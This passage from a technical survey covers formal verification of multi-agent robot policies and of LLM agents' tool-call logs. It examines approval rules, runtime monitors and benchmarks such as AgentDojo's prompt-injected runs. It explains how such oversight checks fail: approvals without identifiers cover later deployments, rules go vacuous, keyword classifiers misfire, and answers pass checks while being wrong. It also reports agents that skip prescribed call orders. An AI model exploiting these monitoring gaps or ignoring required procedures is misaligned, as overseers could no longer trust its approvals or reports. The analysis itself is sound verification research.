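Almanac trains a joint policy for a fixed set of formulas, whereas Yalcinkaya and colleagues train one that takes the formulas as input. Each agent has its own task automaton and sees the automata of the whole team, which are reduced at every step to what remains to be done. This matters in a building like the one in the two-robot example, because robot 1 has a reason to stand on the switch only if robot 2 needs the doorway. Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained agents in a grid world of buttons and doors, where the agents learned to hold doors open for each other.

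The team earns a reward when every automaton accepts, and each agent earns a bonus for completing its own task. Without the bonus, no version of the method learned well. In theory the bonus leaves the best joint policy unchanged because later terms cancel it, but only if it counts as zero when the episode ends. The printed definition omits this condition, so in an episode of 200 steps with γ = 0.99, an agent that finishes its own task would keep about 0.13 even if the team fails. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner set a similar term to zero at the last step.

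Training used random automata with at most five states, and the tests included automata with up to ten. A second network, the encoder, turns each automaton into a list of numbers for the policy. It is either trained together with the policy or trained beforehand and frozen. The table shows success rates for tasks that consist of visiting tokens in a given order, averaged over five training runs with 1,000 episodes each.

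| Layout | Agents | Learned encoder, up to 5 states | Learned encoder, up to 10 states | Pretrained encoder, up to 10 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 2 | 92.0% | 77.8% | 67.7% |
| Rooms | 2 | 91.5% | 85.1% | 72.3% |
| Buttons | 4 | 72.5% | 34.5% | 48.2% |
| Rooms | 4 | 75.6% | 39.4% | 53.9% |

The pretrained encoder helps with larger tasks only in teams of four, where about half the episodes still fail. Adding tokens that an agent must never touch makes the larger tasks even harder, and the success rate with the pretrained encoder is then 28 per cent on the four-agent buttons layout. All the baselines are reduced versions of the same method because Yalcinkaya and colleagues knew of no earlier method for this problem.

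These rates are averages over random tasks. A team with a rate of 75 per cent could always succeed at three quarters of the tasks and never at the rest, so anyone who needs a particular formula satisfied has to test that formula. The method also assumes that once an automaton accepts, it keeps accepting. This limits the method to guarantee properties such as F g2 and excludes any requirement that a robot stay at its goal.

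### Planning the order and learning the moves

*SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a central planner to break each formula into a sequence of subtasks of the form "reach this while avoiding that" and to decide which robot does what and when. Each robot has a network trained to carry out single subtasks, so a new formula needs a new plan but no retraining.

The specification language adds operators for ordering and counting. "d Req s" means the same as the door rule (¬d) U s. "d EachReq s" requires a press before every separate passage, with the doorway empty from the press until robot 2 enters. Both allow the switch to be released before the passage, so neither replaces G(d → s). Sync counts robots at a single step, like F [a, m] in cLTL+, and Async counts them across steps, like [F a, m].

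The planner never builds the automaton for the whole specification. In the scaling tests, that automaton averaged about 99 states for three robots, 1,800 for five and more than 118,000 for ten, while the planner's search tree grew only from about 8 nodes to 13.

Guo and colleagues compared SpecMAGIC with the automata-conditioned method on three simulated robots that move continuously among coloured regions and sense them by lidar. The "longer" formulas require longer sequences of subtasks than the automata-conditioned policies were trained on. Each success rate comes from five training runs with 100 trajectories per run.

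| Formula | Automata-conditioned | SpecMAGIC | Automata-conditioned, longer | SpecMAGIC, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks | 21% | 95% | 4% | 96% |
| With ordering | not supported | 94% | not supported | 84% |
| With counting | not supported | 95% | not supported | 94% |
| With both | not supported | 91% | not supported | 83% |

The gap is large, but it can't be attributed to planning alone. The automata-conditioned method assumes that agents observe the full state, and these robots have only lidar. SpecMAGIC also has a central planner at run time, whereas the other method's agents act without communicating. Even the longer formulas consist of the kind of subtask that SpecMAGIC's networks were trained on, so the results show that the planner can combine familiar skills in new ways, but not that the networks can handle unfamiliar ones.

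The team can also change size without retraining, but with three, five or ten robots, policies do worse in teams larger than the ones they trained in because the space becomes more crowded.

Guo and colleagues prove that every plan the planner returns satisfies the formula, but the proof does not cover how the networks carry out the plan. For the longer formulas with ordering and counting, 8 per cent of trajectories violated the formula and another 9 per cent neither satisfied nor violated it.

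### What a convergence theorem says about one network

A convergence theorem describes the limit of training under stated conditions, but the network under test comes from a run that stopped after finitely many steps, usually with an algorithm the theorem does not cover. Adalat and colleagues prove convergence only for Nash-Q with a table of values, and one condition is that training keeps updating every reachable combination of state and joint action. They note that the methods they use with neural networks have no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

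Reaching an equilibrium would not guarantee that the policies meet each agent's requirement either. Their version of Nash-Q selects the equilibrium with the highest total value. If one equilibrium gives two agents satisfaction probabilities of 1.0 and 0.5 and another gives both 0.7, it selects the first, because its total is 1.5 rather than 1.4. If each agent needs at least 0.6, only the second equilibrium meets the requirement.

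A joint policy trained on the formula needs the same checks as one trained on any other reward. After training, an engineer has to fix the weights and the way the networks select actions, run new episodes, and evaluate the original formula on them without discounting, shaping or softened labels. A claim about unlimited time still needs a model or a certificate.

Training on the formula also makes independent labels more important. If a detector wrongly reports g2 whenever robot 2 parks on a shiny patch of floor, training rewards the robot for parking there, and a checker that uses the same detector records a success. An external tracking system that measures robot 2's position would reveal the error.

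## Checking the logs of language-model agents

A robot's labels depend on sensors and detectors. A language-model agent acts by sending messages and calling tools, such as a function that deploys a new version of a program. The software that executes these calls can log each one, and the log is then the trace, with one event per step.

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) gives two typical requirements. A transaction agent must not invest before a planning agent has calculated the risk, and every user request must eventually get a final response. For agents that maintain software, the corresponding formulas are

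(¬deploy) W approve and G(request → F answer).

The approval rule, which uses weak until, is a safety property. The answer rule is a response formula, so the log of an unfinished run is not enough to determine whether it holds.

### One approval, many deployments

Suppose the log of a run contains these events:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | request(r1) | approve(v1) | deploy(v1) | deploy(v2) | answer(r1) |

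Nobody approved version v2, yet (¬deploy) W approve is true because it constrains nothing after step 1. The rule has to compare identifiers. For every version x,

(¬deploy(x)) W approve(x).

This formula is false for x = v2. An equivalent version uses a past-time operator, G(deploy(x) → O approve(x)), where O ("once") means "at this step or an earlier one". Requests need identifiers too, because a single answer after ten requests satisfies G(request → F answer). The stricter rule is G(request(r) → F answer(r)) for every request r.

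The identifier must also refer to exactly what the person approved. If x is only the name of a patch, an approval still counts after someone has changed the code. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, discusses a committer agent that may merge a patch only if a test agent and a security agent have both cleared that same version. The condition on the test agent's history is

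(status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S (status = passed),

where S ("since") means that the tests passed at some point and the condition on the left has held ever since. A later failure or the start of a new test round therefore cancels the pass.

The verdict can also depend on whose log the monitor reads. In Bollig's example, the test agent finds a failure, but its message is still on the way when the committer decides. A central log ordered by sending time shows a merge after a failure. Bollig's monitor uses only events that the committer could know about, so it permits the merge. The central log shows whether a faulty version was merged, but judging whether the committer followed its rule requires the committer's view.

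### Replaying recorded runs

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed workshop paper, tests approval rules on three existing collections of logs. The five rules have the form G(risky(a) → O approved(a)) and cover deletions, disabled protections, payments, exports and device settings. The researchers checked the rules on the STAC logs with MonPoly, a monitor for temporal formulas with data and time bounds, and on the other two collections with their own monitor.

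AgentDojo contains runs in which agents encounter malicious instructions in the data they read. STAC contains chains of tool calls that end in a harmful step, and R-Judge contains records labelled safe or unsafe. The AgentDojo results below are for GPT-4o, an older model.

| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Runs with a logged approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) | 0 of 6,899 |
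| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | – | 6 of 483 |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) | 2 of 571 |

The last column shows why the false alarms occur. Without approvals in the log, the rule reduces to G ¬risky(a), and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would give the same verdicts. A vacuity check would reveal this, because replacing "approved" with "false" changes no verdict on AgentDojo. Approvals are impossible there, since the user writes one message at the start and the agent then works alone. In τ-bench, a collection in which the agent is required to ask before changing anything, 52.5 per cent of 1,980 runs contain a permission before the change. But τ-bench does not label attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

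In the STAC test, Kekatos and colleagues also left out the identifier that the rule needs. When they converted the recorded calls into events for the monitor, they kept the run number but not the object, so one approval would cover every later risky action in that run. The recordings identify the object in only 34.2 per cent of the chains. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields per event, including the object, the time and an approval identifier.

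Rules that used identifiers raised fewer false alarms. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule against all transfers flagged 11 of 25 harmless runs. A rule against transfers to payees who had not appeared earlier in the account data flagged six, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. The printed formula, G(transfer(p) ∧ ¬O known_payee(p)), describes the violation instead of the rule, which should be G(transfer(p) → O known_payee(p)).

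### How well agents keep to a prescribed order

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026, preprint) measures whether agents follow a procedure. The tasks were generated from 12 templates with simple arithmetic tools, and the constraints for each task were derived from a reference run. Seven models completed 360 runs each without intervention. The table shows four of these models.

| Model | Order checks passed | Call-count checks passed | Compliance score | Correct answers |
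|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.2% | 98.3% | 0.909 | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 68.6% | 88.9% | 0.874 | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.3% | 95.0% | 0.735 | 94.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11.1% | 87.2% | 0.617 | 32.5% |

Of the six groups of constraints, every model did worst on the overall order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always gave the right answer but rarely made its calls in the required order, so correct answers are poor evidence that an agent followed the procedure. The compliance score is a weighted share of satisfied constraints, not a satisfaction probability, so Qwen3.5-397B can score 0.909 while failing 38 per cent of its order checks. Some violations may be harmless, since agents sometimes make calls in parallel that the reference run makes one after another.

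The same constraints can block calls during a run. Before each call, the monitor adds the call to the log and checks whether the extended log violates a constraint in a way that no later call could repair. This check can enforce order, but G(search → F cite) can only be judged when the run ends, because a later cite could still satisfy it. In the milder of two settings, the agent receives a warning when a call is blocked, and the call goes through if the agent repeats it. Compliance rose for five of the seven models in this setting, but order is not guaranteed. The stricter setting ends a run after repeated violations. Elkoussy and Perez write that it gave the worst compliance for four models, but their table shows this for only three.

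### Proving order from the coordinating program

Monitoring covers only the runs that took place. To cover every run, an engineer can check the program that coordinates the agents, which calls the language models, passes on their messages and executes their tool calls. The model checker treats each language model as a component that may return anything, so it does not need the weights. Suppose the program works like this:

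1. On a request, call the model.
2. If the model proposes deploy(x), look for approve(x) in the record. If it is there, deploy x. Otherwise ask a person, and record approve(x) if the person agrees. Then call the model again.
3. If the model returns an answer, send it and stop.
4. If the model returns anything else, such as a search, carry it out if possible and call the model again.

Only step 2 deploys anything, and only if the record contains the approval. Every path therefore satisfies (¬deploy(x)) W approve(x) for every x, whatever the model returns, provided that only this program can deploy. If the approval rule were only an instruction in the model's prompt, the proof would fail, because the model might propose deploy(v1) before v1 was approved and the program would carry it out.

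*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) uses a solver to check each proposed tool call against a temporal specification. The paper proves that if the log satisfied the specification before a call, it still does afterwards.

In the preprint *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) automatically extract a program's structure from four common agent frameworks as a graph whose nodes are model calls, tools and human decisions. Their tool combines this graph with the automaton for a policy and searches every path, as in the product construction for Markov chains but without probabilities. They tested it on 18 workflows and 15 policies that they had written themselves. Five workflows had structural defects such as dead ends, and ten had no human step. The search also found a missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow did not reveal. The structural checks take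 about 0.1 seconds on a graph of 5,000 nodes, although the test workflows had at most 12 nodes.

One of the 15 policies, "Deploy approval", does not express its purpose. Its formula, deploy → F approve, allows the approval to come after the deployment. The tool also treats this form as "approve must occur before the next deploy", which makes it a safety property, but a workflow that deploys once and never gets approval still satisfies it.

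Another check in the same tool does test the order. It removes all human nodes from the graph and searches for a path to the sensitive tool. If it finds none, every path to the sensitive tool passes through a human node first. But if the workflow loops back and deploys again, one visit to the human node covers all later rounds, just as one approval does in the formula without identifiers. A visit also does not show that the person approved, unless the only path from that node to the sensitive tool is the one for approval.

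In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) generate the agents' programs from a single description of the whole workflow. They give a machine-checked proof that the generated programs preserve the order in the description and cannot deadlock. The description must still contain the right order. In their first example, a planner can send a plan to a human reviewer and an executor without waiting for the review, so the executor may finish before the reviewer has read the plan.

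These checks have so far covered small workflows. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no study that model-checks realistic long tasks, which may involve hundreds of actions.

### Why answers need a fairness assumption

The four-step program guarantees the order of approval and deployment, but not that every request is eventually answered. A model that may return anything could return another search call every time, or it could never return. Both behaviours violate G(request(r) → F answer(r)), so the model checker correctly reports a counterexample.

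A proof has to exclude such behaviours with a *fairness assumption*. *TLA-Verus* (2026) gives a common version, now usually called weak fairness: if an action stays enabled, the system eventually takes it. If "the call returns" is such an action, this rules out a call that hangs forever. It does not rule out endless searches, because every call returns and the opportunity to answer disappears while each search runs. For a program that handles one request at a time, a stronger assumption excludes them:

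G F call → G F answer.

If the program calls the model infinitely often, the model must answer infinitely often. Together, the two assumptions imply that every request gets an answer, provided the program keeps running and its tools return. But the stronger assumption is about the language model, and neither checking the program nor running any finite number of tests can confirm it.

Existing proofs for language-model agents mostly do not establish that a run will eventually finish. Bollig and colleagues assume that loops end and do not claim that model calls return. Their deadlock theorem shows that every unfinished run can be completed, but not that it will be. *MENTOR* (2026) blocks an agent's final "done" call until the task is complete. This enforces (¬done) W complete, a safety property that an agent also satisfies if it never finishes.

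*RECEIPT* (2026) addresses operations that may not return. Two model checkers explored every interleaving of its protocol's modelled steps, with a program able to exit between any two steps. Five of seven properties failed without the protocol's rules, and none failed with them. The checkers also confirmed that a reply to a running program remains reachable, meaning that at least one path leads to a reply, but not necessarily every path.

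The same imbalance exists for consensus protocols, which distributed computers use to agree on a result. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026) reports that liveness proofs for these protocols are much rarer than safety proofs, because liveness proofs depend on assumptions about timeouts, message delivery and scheduling.

A time limit makes a weaker guarantee possible without any assumption about the model. If the program stops each call after 60 seconds and sends a failure notice after ten calls without an answer, it satisfies

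G(request(r) → F(answer(r) ∨ failure(r))).

This proof assumes only that the timer works, the program keeps running, and similar limits apply to the tools and to the wait for human approval. The user always gets a response, but it may be a failure notice.

### Exact events and judged ones

A proof that every request gets an answer does not show that the answers are good. A program can evaluate some propositions in these formulas more reliably than others.

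| Proposition | How a program evaluates it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| The agent called deploy with argument v2 | Reads the call record | Exact |
| A person approved v2 | Reads an approval record with the identifier v2 | Exact; a judge must interpret free text such as "looks fine" |
| Request r received a reply | Matches message identifiers | Exact |
| The call was destructive | Looks up the tool's class | Depends on the classification |
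| The answer was adequate | Asks a person or a language model | Fallible |

Even an exact record of a call does not show that the deployment succeeded. The tool has to report that as a separate event.

Classifying tools by name introduces errors. Kekatos and colleagues' keyword rules exactly matched hand-made labels for 47 of 54 tool names. An early version of the rules treated some Slack tools as approvals because their names contained "ack". Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent.

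Labeling propositions about meaning usually requires another language model. In *MENTOR*, that model assigns the labels from the task and some of the tool outputs, so the formal check is only as reliable as the model.

Elkoussy and Perez compared an exact check with a judge of this kind. The check accepts an answer about a code repository if every file name, identifier and number in it appeared in some tool output. The judge, another language model, decides whether the log supports every claim in the answer. The check accepts 20.9 per cent of answers and the judge 6.4 per cent. They agree on 77.6 per cent of runs, but two independent raters with these acceptance rates would agree on about 75 per cent. The figures imply that more than half of the answers the judge accepted had failed the exact check, so they do not support Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treats passing the check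 as necessary but not sufficient.

An answer that names nothing passes the exact check automatically, and refusals account for most of the improvement when the larger models were told to use only retrieved evidence. An answer can also be wrong and still pass. With the default prompt, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, passed the check in 51.8 per cent of runs, but its answer both passed and was correct in only 3.4 per cent.
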